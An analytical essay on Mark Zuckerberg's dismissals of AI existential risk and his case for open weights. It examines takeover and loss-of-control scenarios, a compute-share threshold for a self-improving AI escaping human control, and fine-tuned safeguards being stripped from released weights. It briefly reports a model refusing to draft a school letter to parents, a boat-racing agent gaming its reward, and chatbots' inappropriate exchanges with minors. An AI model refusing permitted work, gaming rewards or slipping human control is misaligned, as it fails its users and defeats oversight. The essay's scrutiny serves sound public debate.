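# Mark Zuckerberg's public dismissals of existential risk from AI

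## What did Zuckerberg say about AI doomsday warnings in 2016 and 2017?

Mark Zuckerberg is the co-founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and was called Facebook until 2021. Since 2016 he has publicly rejected warnings that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or escape its control. Many people share that opinion, but few of them control a company that builds advanced AI and decides how to release it. In August 2026, Meta's openly available models were the largest from any American developer, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026). That month he published an essay on superintelligence in which he still complained about talk of "doom".

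Some terms recur throughout the debate. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend; Zuckerberg means the goals of the individual user. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it, which Zuckerberg usually calls "open source". He uses "balance of power" to describe a state in which many people's AI agents check one another and no single system dominates. A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The early debate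 was almost entirely about existential risk and superintelligence, and the other terms entered Zuckerberg's argument later.

### A dinner in 2014 and a Facebook post in 2016

Zuckerberg's main opponent in those years was Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In August 2014 Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Zuckerberg thought this alarmist. The New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that he invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, California, on 19 November 2014, along with two researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives. The Facebook side tried to talk Musk out of his fears and failed. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told the table, according to Yann LeCun, who led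 the laboratory and was one of the guests. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail.

In early 2016, Zuckerberg wrote a Facebook post about his plan to build an AI assistant for his house. A blogger later copied it under the title *Mark Zuckerberg's Words on AI* (2016). Zuckerberg wrote that AI was good at recognising patterns, which it learned from thousands of labelled examples, but bad at common sense, meaning the ability to apply knowledge from one area to an unfamiliar situation. He said researchers' best guess at how to teach common sense was to let a system observe the world and try things out, but nobody knew how to make that work in general. He rejected the idea that cheaper computing power would close the gap by itself. "We fundamentally do not understand how general learning works," he wrote, and near the end he added, "We should not be afraid of AI." That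 February, at Mobile World Congress, a phone-industry fair in Barcelona, he said "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016).

This argument bears somewhat on whether a catastrophe is likely, but mostly on when one could happen. If nobody knows how to build a general intelligence, a hostile one will not appear next year. The post did not address what would happen once somebody knew how. The argument also depended on a forecast about research, and Zuckerberg's own laboratory was having trouble with such forecasts. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, unveiled AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the European champion at the board game Go. Top researchers had thought this was a decade away, and Metz noted that two weeks earlier LeCun had called the existence of such a machine unlikely. Playing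 Go is very different from having common sense, so AlphaGo did not refute Zuckerberg, but it was a reason to be less confident in his timetable.

### The "hysterical" remark

Later in February, Zuckerberg gave a long interview in Berlin to Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published it on Sunday 28 February. The most widely repeated line was about Musk. Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI*, for instance, had Zuckerberg characterising Musk's warnings as "hysterical", but it was Döpfner who introduced the word. As the Italian blog mantellini.it (2016) quoted the exchange, Döpfner described Musk's worry that AI could one day take over from humans and asked whether it was "a valid fear" or a hysterical one. "I think it is more hysterical," Zuckerberg answered. He was choosing the harsher of two options Döpfner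 had offered, so his answer was a little milder than the headlines suggested, but it was still a plain dismissal.

He also gave Döpfner a reason, which Business Insider reported in *Mark Zuckerberg*: "The default is that all the machines that we build serve humans." He expected that to continue "unless we really mess something up". He said machines would overtake people only if people programmed them to. He also said chess computers win because their designers built them to play chess, and that they did not just learn the game.

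This is a stronger claim than the one in the Facebook post, because it would hold however capable the machines became. The two sides differ over what it implies, since Musk could accept it and reply that people mess things up all the time. A machine can also do harm without being instructed to. Metz described an experiment at OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk helped to found in 2015, in which researchers trained a system to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing video game. The system scored its points while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. Nobody had programmed it to ram anything. The researchers had rewarded points, but they wanted a good race. A simulated boat is easy to switch off and retrain, so the experiment is little evidence of whether people could do the same with a system that outthinks them. But it does show that "messing up" includes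 ordinary mistakes by competent people, and Zuckerberg didn't estimate how often those would happen.

Zuckerberg expected engineers to work out safety along the way. He compared people worried about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. People built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards, he said, and nobody would have flown if they had insisted on the opposite order. His history is fair enough, but engineers could learn from plane crashes because each one left nearly everyone in the world alive to study it, which an existential catastrophe by definition would not.

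### Musk's speech and the Facebook Live answer

Musk drew the same contrast the following summer. On 15 July 2017, at a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island, Nevada governor Brian Sandoval asked him whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs. Musk said that robots would do everything better than people, but that he had a bigger worry. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had harmed some people without destroying society, whereas AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".

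Musk therefore argued for regulating AI early. Governments usually set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen, the public protests, and companies resist, which takes many years. A society can survive that delay when the harm is limited, but Musk argued that with AI it would be fatal. He also made an argument about competition that does not depend on any view of superintelligence. A company that holds back while its rival builds AI will lose ("they will crush you"), and its shareholders will ask why it is not going faster. No company can stop alone to check that its systems are safe without falling behind, so a regulator has to make all of them stop together. Musk also said that he opposed over-regulation.

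The speech had weak spots. Musk told the governors to be concerned partly because he had seen the most advanced AI, a claim none of them could check. His scenario was also purely hypothetical. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported his example of an AI that pushes up the value of defence investments by starting a war through hacking and disinformation. Still, the example is a fair answer to what Zuckerberg had told Döpfner, since nobody in it programs the machine to attack people. Musk also remarked that people would not react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people". Two weeks later an essayist in Quillette (2017) protested that serious thinkers on AI safety "are never talking about cartoonish killer robots", though Musk had just used that image.

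On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg was streaming live on Facebook from his backyard in Palo Alto. About 50 minutes in, a viewer mentioned a recent interview in which Musk had named AI as his largest fear for the future, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* quoted much of the answer. Zuckerberg said he had "pretty strong opinions on this" and was optimistic in general ("I think you can build things and the world gets better") and especially about AI. He said he did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". "It's really negative," he said, and "in some ways I actually think it is pretty irresponsible".

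Zuckerberg said AI was already helping to diagnose diseases and match patients with the right drugs, and that it would bring better care to people who would otherwise go without. Car accidents were still one of the top causes of death, he said, and AI that eliminated them would be "a dramatic improvement". He acknowledged that technology "can generally always be used for good and bad", and that people need to be careful about what they build, how they build it and how others will use it. But he found calls to slow AI down "really questionable". He said anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis, and he could not see how people did that "in good conscience".

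Musk replied early on Tuesday 25 July, after a Twitter user tagged him in a post sharing a news story about the broadcast. "I've talked to Mark about this," he wrote. "His understanding of the subject is limited." When another user asked for a well-written piece with strong arguments to win over sceptics, Musk answered that a movie on the subject was coming soon, as Samuelson (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*.

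That evening Zuckerberg posted on Facebook to congratulate his researchers on winning an award for a paper at a computer-vision conference. In a passage quoted by City A.M. in *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* (2017), he wrote that he was optimistic partly because better basic research improves many systems at once, from medical diagnosis and self-driving cars to Facebook's News Feed. He did not mention Musk. In *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, Vanian (2017) read the reference to the award as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was more than "limited".

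### Which of these claims concern the likelihood of catastrophe?

In his Facebook Live answer, Zuckerberg said very little about the risk of AI escaping control. He talked mostly about the benefits of AI, and Musk, whose own company was building self-driving cars, agreed about those. Even if all the benefits arrived on schedule, a later, more capable system could still escape control, and the same research might well lead to both outcomes.

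The argument that slowing AI would lead to avoidable deaths has force, but whether it justifies rejecting a delay depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would lead to a million deaths that better cars and medicine would have prevented. Counting only the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 7,500. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a million should therefore reject the delay, while someone who puts it at one in ten should accept it if they think a year of safety work would reduce that risk by even a small fraction. Zuckerberg gave no figure for the risk, and neither did Musk in his warning to the governors, though Musk did offer estimates in later years.

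Zuckerberg also conflated "slowing down" AI with being "against" it, and superintelligence with diagnosis software. His post of early 2016 had distinguished the latter two, describing tumour recognition as pattern recognition and general intelligence as a different, unsolved problem. On that account, a government could restrain work on general intelligence without restraining work on diagnosis software. His post of 25 July suggests a possible reply, although he did not present it as one. If advances in basic research feed every application at once, slowing that research would also slow progress on cancer scans.

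Calling the warnings irresponsible is not evidence that they are wrong. Warning people about a real danger is a public service, so the charge only works if the listener already believes the danger is negligible. The only remark in Zuckerberg's answer about likelihood is also the most casual one, that people build things and the world gets better. Technology's record is some reason to expect further improvement, but it is a record of harms that societies survived, which was Musk's point about cars, drugs and planes.

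LeCun made a better case against Musk than Zuckerberg, his employer, did. In a comment quoted by City A.M., LeCun wrote that calling for regulation because superintelligent AI might soon take over was like founding the Federal Aviation Administration in 1870, decades before anyone could build a plane that flew under control. LeCun added that Zuckerberg's view was the mainstream one in the field. The World Economic Forum gave this some support in *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*, reporting that AI leaders generally expected it to take several decades for computers to come close to human intelligence.

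Musk narrowed his proposal within weeks. On a Tesla earnings call in early August, as Korosec (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, he said that government should first have "insight", which he distinguished from oversight, and only then decide what rules were appropriate. He denied that he wanted to stop the development of AI. This version mostly avoids LeCun's objection, because a government can study a technology before there is anything to license, and studying it doesn't keep safer cars off the road. But Musk had gone further with the governors, telling them he wanted regulators to make companies pause, so when Zuckerberg attacked people who wanted to slow AI down, he was responding to a position Musk had taken.

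Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Metz in 2018 that he found both men's views extreme. He thought the threat had not yet arrived and that the time to prepare was before it did. By then Zuckerberg had partly conceded a related point. Testifying before Congress that April about data privacy and misinformation on Facebook, he said that many of the company's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand". In 2016 he had assured Döpfner that machines would surpass people only if people designed them to.

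## Why did he defend open weights in 2023 and 2024, and do his reasons hold?

When Zuckerberg called doomsday warnings irresponsible in 2017, he had no general-purpose AI model to give away. In February 2023, Meta shared Llama, a language model with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with outside researchers, and it soon leaked to the public. People who feared AI now had a more specific complaint, that he was putting a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors. He answered it in two long podcast interviews, and in both he was more careful than he had been in 2017.

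### Intelligence and autonomy

On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2023, Zuckerberg gave mostly practical reasons for openness. Good researchers want to share their work, so a company that lets them do so can hire them. Training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he didn't want the technology to belong to a few big companies. Outsiders also improved what Meta gave away. Volunteers had rewritten Llama's software to run on a laptop, and Meta's own versions now needed much less computing power. On safety, he argued that open-source software tends to be more secure because more people look for holes in it, and he expected the same of AI.

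He made these arguments only about the models of the day. Llama was about a tenth the size of the largest models from OpenAI and Google, and nobody thought it was close to superintelligence. He said Meta would have to think much harder about a model that was closer to superintelligence, and that the company had not decided what it would do.

Fridman asked Zuckerberg whether he worried about existential risk as Eliezer Yudkowsky does, a researcher known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In 2017 Zuckerberg had said he did not understand people with such worries. Now he said that he had to think about so grave a concern when serious people raised it about his own work, and that he had spent quite a bit of time doing so. He had concluded that current models were far from posing that danger. He also worried that focusing on unlikely catastrophes would distract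 companies from fraud and scams, which were almost certain to come.

He then argued that people in the safety debate conflate intelligence with autonomy. In the human brain, he said, older, simpler structures supply the impulses, and the neocortex does the thinking needed to satisfy them. An AI could likewise be far more intelligent than a person and still serve as a tool. A virus, by contrast, has almost no intelligence but does great harm because it spreads by itself. He therefore thought policymakers should concentrate on autonomy and work out how to govern it before developers build systems that have goals or make many decisions on their own.

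The distinction is sound, but the analogy is less comforting than he made it seem. A neocortex serving hunger, fear and status was enough to put humans in charge of every other large animal. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with open weights. A language model by itself only produces output, and it becomes an agent when somebody writes software that lets it use tools and keep working towards a goal. Once the weights are public, anybody can write that software, so Meta cannot decide how much autonomy its model gets. Meta has also pursued autonomy in its own work. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a downloadable model "built for coding and agentic work" that excels at long tasks.

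### The case he made to Patel

Zuckerberg gave his fullest defence of open weights in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, on the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters*). He repeated that intelligence can be "pretty separated from consciousness, agency, and things like that", and added three claims.

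One of his reasons was that physical limits make a runaway unlikely. Chips were scarce and energy was scarcer, so he doubted that AI would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, as some people feared. Big data centres drew 50 to 150 megawatts, nobody had built a one-gigawatt data centre, and new power plants and transmission lines take years to get permits. Patel described a slower runaway, in which a model repeatedly produces better training data and learns from it over months or years. Zuckerberg said that could happen within the limits of a model's architecture, but he did not find "the runaway case" particularly likely.

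This is a good argument against "overnight" but a weaker one against "within a few years". Zuckerberg told Patel that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, which had 70 billion parameters and was less than a year old. Models can evidently improve a good deal without new power plants. Power capacity was growing too, and by October 2026 Meta was expanding its AI infrastructure past five gigawatts across all its sites, according to *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026).

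A year later he had moved some way towards the other side. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, recorded in April 2025, Patel described the view that AI which fully automates AI research could compress years of progress into weeks or months. Zuckerberg called this "pretty compelling" and said Meta was building a coding agent to advance Llama research. He still expected bottlenecks, and gave a good example. Meta's advertising team had tried automating its experiments and found that its staff already had more good ideas than it had computers or users to test them on. If other kinds of research work the same way, having many more ideas will speed up progress less than people expect, but this is little evidence about whether anyone will control the result.

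He also said he stayed up at night "worrying more about an untrustworthy actor", such as a hostile government or company, having a very strong AI than about the AI itself doing something bad. He asked Patel to imagine a hacker who travels back in time a year or two, knowing all the security holes that people have found in between. That hacker could break into almost anything. A very intelligent AI could probably find those holes by itself, so anyone who had the only such AI would have the same advantage.

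He proposed the remedy that he thought had worked for ordinary software. When programmers fix a hole in an open-source program, the fix reaches banks, hospitals and governments, and "the world can get upgraded together pretty quickly". He expected widely deployed AI to be "hardened progressively over time" in the same way, with many systems keeping one another in check.

### Patel's objections

Patel asked how any of this would still work after open release. Developers make a model refuse dangerous requests largely through fine-tuning, which is extra training after the main round, and anyone who has the weights can undo it with more training. Patel gave the example of a future model that could look at somebody's Petri dish and explain why their smallpox sample had not grown. Zuckerberg answered, "That's true." He said most people would use the model as it came, but some in bad faith would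 "try to strip out all the bad stuff", and he agreed that this was an issue. He offered no way to prevent it and went back to the danger of concentration.

Patel then asked how the existence of open models would stop somebody from causing mayhem with one. Zuckerberg said an attacker with a weaker AI will have less success against a system defended by a stronger one. Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons were not like that. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg said. He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training, and accepted that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had an AI to counter them.

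Patel also wanted Meta to write down in advance what would make it withhold a model, as other laboratories had done. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side" but said Meta concentrated on everyday harms such as violence and fraud. Meta later wrote such rules in its *Frontier AI Framework* and announced a stricter version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta therefore officially plans for the scenario that Zuckerberg accused "naysayers" of drumming up in 2017.

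### Does wide release make software safer?

Zuckerberg has used "hardening" to mean two different things. He mostly meant, when speaking to Fridman, that public scrutiny makes the AI model safer, while in his interview with Patel he meant that widely shared AI makes everyone else's software safer.

The claim about models depends heavily on a loose comparison with ordinary open-source code. Programmers can read code line by line, whereas a model's parameters are billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. A bank installs security updates to protect itself, but a criminal who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a safer version. Zuckerberg seemed aware of the difficulty in April 2025, when he told Patel that a model with ties to another government might insert vulnerabilities into the code it writes, which that country could exploit later. Many of those foreign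 models had open weights, so he would have had much less to worry about if scrutiny reliably exposed such vulnerabilities.

His own analogy shows a gap in the claim about everyone else's software. The time-travelling hacker wins by knowing about the holes before the people who could close them. If everyone learns about the holes on the same day, defenders still have to close all of them, while an attacker needs to find only one that is still open. His reply to Patel also assumed that the defender had the stronger AI, but an open release gives both sides the same one.

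In August 2026, Zuckerberg tried to fill the gap in his 2024 argument with an essay on superintelligence, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that defenders will have more computing power, so they can get more out of the same models, and that some will also have better models. He proposed that laboratories give the government intermediate checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), along with engineers to fix critical systems before the model's public release. This argument is better, but it relies on a trusted group having a stronger AI than everyone else for a while, whereas the 2024 argument relied on everyone being upgraded together.

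As evidence, he cited companies, such as the AI model host Hugging Face, that had used open models to patch vulnerabilities during recent security incidents. So open models do help defenders, but in 2026 finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers may yet deal with many of the others, and open models could help them write the patches, but a shortage of AI is clearly not the only cause of the delay.

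Attackers have not gained a large advantage. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) gives VulnCheck's estimate that they exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. But because the number of recorded flaws has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too, which does not suggest that the world is getting more secure.

Open models also trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open model, which was Chinese, about three months behind in general ability in early December 2026, and the best American one about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Zuckerberg sees the lag as a reason to push open models harder, since people who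 depend on them are exposed to anyone with a stronger model. But it also gives defenders about half a year to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar and strip its safeguards. If maintainers fix flaws as slowly as the ledger suggests, half a year is probably too short, and narrowing the gap would shorten it further. Zuckerberg expects the problem to disappear once superintelligence makes most of the world's code "verifiably secure". That may well happen, but it would not help with models released before then.

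### Biological misuse

Zuckerberg was more tentative about biology in the essay, writing that this risk called for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He wanted laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control the physical production of dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He wrote that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy".

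Controlling materials is a sensible idea, since instructions are no use to someone who cannot get the ingredients or equipment. The historical argument is weaker. Attacks may have been rare because few people had both the skill and the wish to carry one out, and Patel's Petri dish example was about an AI that supplies the skill. Waiting for examples is also riskier with open weights. A company that runs a closed model can change it after the first bad incident, but Meta cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. People also cannot be immunized overnight, the way a computer can be updated. A vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and distributed while the disease spreads, and Zuckerberg's proposal to speed up approvals would shorten only part of that process.

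### What counts as a "qualitative change"?

Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta might not release every model. If there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and releasing it seemed irresponsible, "then we won't". When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg would not name one, and said the real question was which bad behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. This left Meta to decide case by case which models to release.

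He also attached a commercial condition. When Patel asked if he would release a perfectly safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop, he said, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." Giving away server designs had saved Meta billions of dollars because suppliers standardised on them. Open models could also keep Meta from depending on a few rivals, the way it depended on Apple and Google for access to phones. But he said the calculation would be "trickier" if the model became "more of the product itself", since Meta would then be giving away what it sold.

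In April 2025 he still sounded committed. He told Patel that other companies might go back to closed models if Meta stopped pushing, and pointed to Android, which had started out open and steadily become more closed. Three months later he published a letter on superintelligence. Fortune (2025) quoted his warning that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In the same letter, quoted by The Decoder, he said Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Such self-improvement could count as a qualitative change, though he called it slow.

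Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, as a proprietary product in April 2026, while Zuckerberg promised open models later (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). On 10 August, the day of his essay, Meta released a small open model called Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). In early September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep closed, and three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology,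 for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

The safety explanation has some support. The July 2025 letter came well before the closed models, and holding back only the strongest system is a reasonable precaution because it gives defenders time to prepare. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and said the model met the framework's thresholds for release. But Patel said people could strip out that kind of training, and Zuckerberg agreed that they would.

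Business explains more of the pattern. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes his 2024 argument that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue". His reason was that Meta did not make its money by selling access to AI. According to *Life After Llama*, critics then accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests, and in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Wang's company, Scale AI, and rebuilt its laboratories. By October 2026, Zuckerberg and Wang's interview on Cheeky Pint had a chapter called "Why the model is the product". Zuckerberg had said in these circumstances that openness would become a trickier calculation.

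Zuckerberg wrote in the August essay that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which also suggests that the pause had more to do with rebuilding a laboratory than with a dangerous capability. Meta has not publicly identified any such capability in Muse Wonder. The safety explanation would be much stronger if Meta published test results showing that the model had crossed one of the framework's thresholds.

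## Can spreading superintelligence widely keep humans in control of it?

In April 2024 Zuckerberg thought a runaway AI was unlikely. By August 2026 he expected people to be using superintelligence within a few years. *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay Meta published on August 10, had a section on existential risk. He had earlier called the concern irresponsible, but here he described it as the worry that AI could gain enough power to stop serving humanity or, at worst, put humanity "in peril". He proposed to address it by giving everyone superintelligence.

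### From conflicting values to competing agents

Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and so could not be benevolent to everyone. He says most developers hope to align one benevolent system by taking enough time, which he calls "fundamentally flawed" because no amount of time will make people agree. He prefers the model of democracies and markets, in which people with competing interests keep one another in check. In his view, no single system can dominate if as many people and businesses as possible have agents to pursue their own goals. Several laboratories building models with different values would add a further check.

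He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, they would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. He reasons the same way about hackers and businesses.

Zuckerberg thinks the "most dangerous scenario" is the leading laboratories training powerful models "and keeping them for themselves", however responsible their reasons sound, because no other system could then check those models. He told Axios he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

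People do have different values, but their disagreements over things like taxes and schools have little to do with extinction, which hardly anyone wants. Those who fear superintelligence mostly fear a system that serves nobody, and a developer who cannot make one system pursue a chosen goal cannot make a billion copies do it either. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, made a similar complaint in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, writing that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a question of who has power rather than whether anyone could control the systems.

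The lawyer example also depends on a court to produce something like justice. A judge whom neither lawyer controls applies rules that the police will enforce, and Zuckerberg does not say who would do this for superintelligent agents. He also assumes that each lawyer is loyal to the client, but whether the agents would be loyal is the point in dispute. Meta plans to offer free versions and auction extra computing power, so the richer litigant could still buy more intelligence.

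### Would people refuse a misaligned agent?

Zuckerberg defines alignment as making agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". He complains that a leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He argues that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, so no company can win billions of users without solving alignment. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, "then we will have solved alignment".

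Spreading superintelligence widely can keep humans in control only if users can recognise a misaligned agent. A billion users will quickly find everyday faults, like booking the wrong flight, but they cannot tell how an agent would behave in a situation that has not yet come up, such as one in which it no longer needs their approval. They may never see a fault that appears only when agents have enough power to act on it.

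Meta's own products show how long even ordinary faults can go unnoticed or uncorrected. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission began looking into what seven companies, including Meta, do to protect children who treat chatbots as companions, according to Fortune (2026). The inquiry followed reports that Meta's chatbots had inappropriate exchanges with minors. Meta introduced parental controls and, in January 2026, paused teenagers' access to its AI characters. By then many people were already using the chatbots. Newton drew a similar lesson from Facebook and Instagram. Billions of people adopted them, and four US states are now seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties for child safety failures. The states may not win, but people keep using products they don't much trust, often because everyone they know uses them.

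An agent can also serve its user perfectly and harm everyone else. Tech Policy Press asked what happens "if people value bullying, harassment and misinformation". Zuckerberg sensibly allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but Meta will have to draw them for its own agents, and he wanted to keep the company's values out of those agents. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, published in the magazine The Argument, Yank-Jacobs (2026) warned more bluntly that everyone, "good, evil, or ambivalent", would have "something like a machine god in their pockets". Checks and balances can work even if some people are bad, but only if nobody can do irreparable damage before the others respond.

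Zuckerberg repeated the argument about users on 15 September, in a post on X distancing himself from other AI leaders' calls for a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that laboratories have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned", since people won't want agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He added that companies face "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). To show that a company can restrain itself, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and hadn't called "for everyone else to do this before we would".

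The delay counts in his favour, because Meta gave up months in a very competitive market. But Meta delayed over faults it already knew of or suspected. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that the company hurriedly repaired a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. Meta caught it in time, and a security flaw is different from a misaligned goal. Still, the flaw remained until just before launch despite several months of extra work, and ordinary customers would have been very unlikely to discover it by using Muse for tasks such as shopping.

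The delay is also hard to reconcile with the August essay. For those months Meta was keeping a system to itself for safety reasons, which is roughly what Zuckerberg had called the most dangerous course. He presumably meant laboratories that hold back their best models indefinitely, but a laboratory can't know in advance how long it will take to make a system safe. Liability also has a limit, because a court can make Meta pay for a data breach but may not exist after an existential catastrophe.

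### Counting the computing power

Zuckerberg's other supporting argument concerns recursive self-improvement, and he raises the main difficulty with it himself. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, a lab that doesn't give them substantial computing power to do so will fall behind. But such a system might find ways "to squeeze 100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

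Zuckerberg's remedy is for people to direct "the significant majority of intelligence". He wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build enough computing power that they can devote most of it to people's own goals and still have enough for self-improvement to stay competitive. In the September post he called this commitment one of the best ways to develop the technology safely.

Suppose a self-improving system runs on a share *s* of the world's compute and gets *k* times as much intelligence from each chip as anyone else. Its effective compute is *ks*, against 1 − *s* for the rest of the world, so it pulls ahead once *s* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 100, Zuckerberg's own figure, and nobody else improves, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. People would have to direct more than 99 per cent of the world's chips to stay ahead. If they directed 80 per cent, which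 most would call a significant majority, the system would pull ahead with any advantage greater than fourfold.

All the largest laboratories have far more compute than the threshold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equal to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The threshold, a 1/101 share, is about 158,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs was using the equivalent of 996,000 H100s that December, with a range from 606,000 to 1.64 million. On the central estimate, Meta could devote 84 per cent of its laboratory's compute to serving people and still reach the threshold with the other 16 per cent. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five laboratories Epoch covered, would need about a quarter of its fleet to reach it. Each laboratory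 could therefore keep the promise Zuckerberg recommends and still build the system it is supposed to prevent.

The hundredfold gain is his illustration, not a forecast. Even a system with more intelligence than everyone else combined would need money, machines or people willing to act for it to turn that intelligence into power. But it might not need that much intelligence to take control, since a dictator can rule a country with far less than half of its brainpower.

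Zuckerberg could reply that the others would improve as well, since he notes elsewhere in the essay that AI companies copy one another's innovations "within months". If the efficiency gains reach the chips that serve the public, the leader's advantage shrinks towards nothing and holding a majority of chips matters again. How well this works depends on how much the leader improves before rivals copy its advances. Suppose copying takes three months. If the leader's efficiency doubles every three months, it is twice as efficient as its rivals and needs a third of the world's compute to pull ahead. If its efficiency doubles every half-month, it is 64 times as efficient and needs about 1.5 per cent. The remedy may well work if self-improvement is slow, but it fails if self-improvement is fast, which was his original worry.

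A laboratory could shorten the delay by moving each improvement straight to its own public service. This would work only if people already controlled the system, because it would have to disclose its methods honestly and engineers would have to understand them well enough to know what they were installing.

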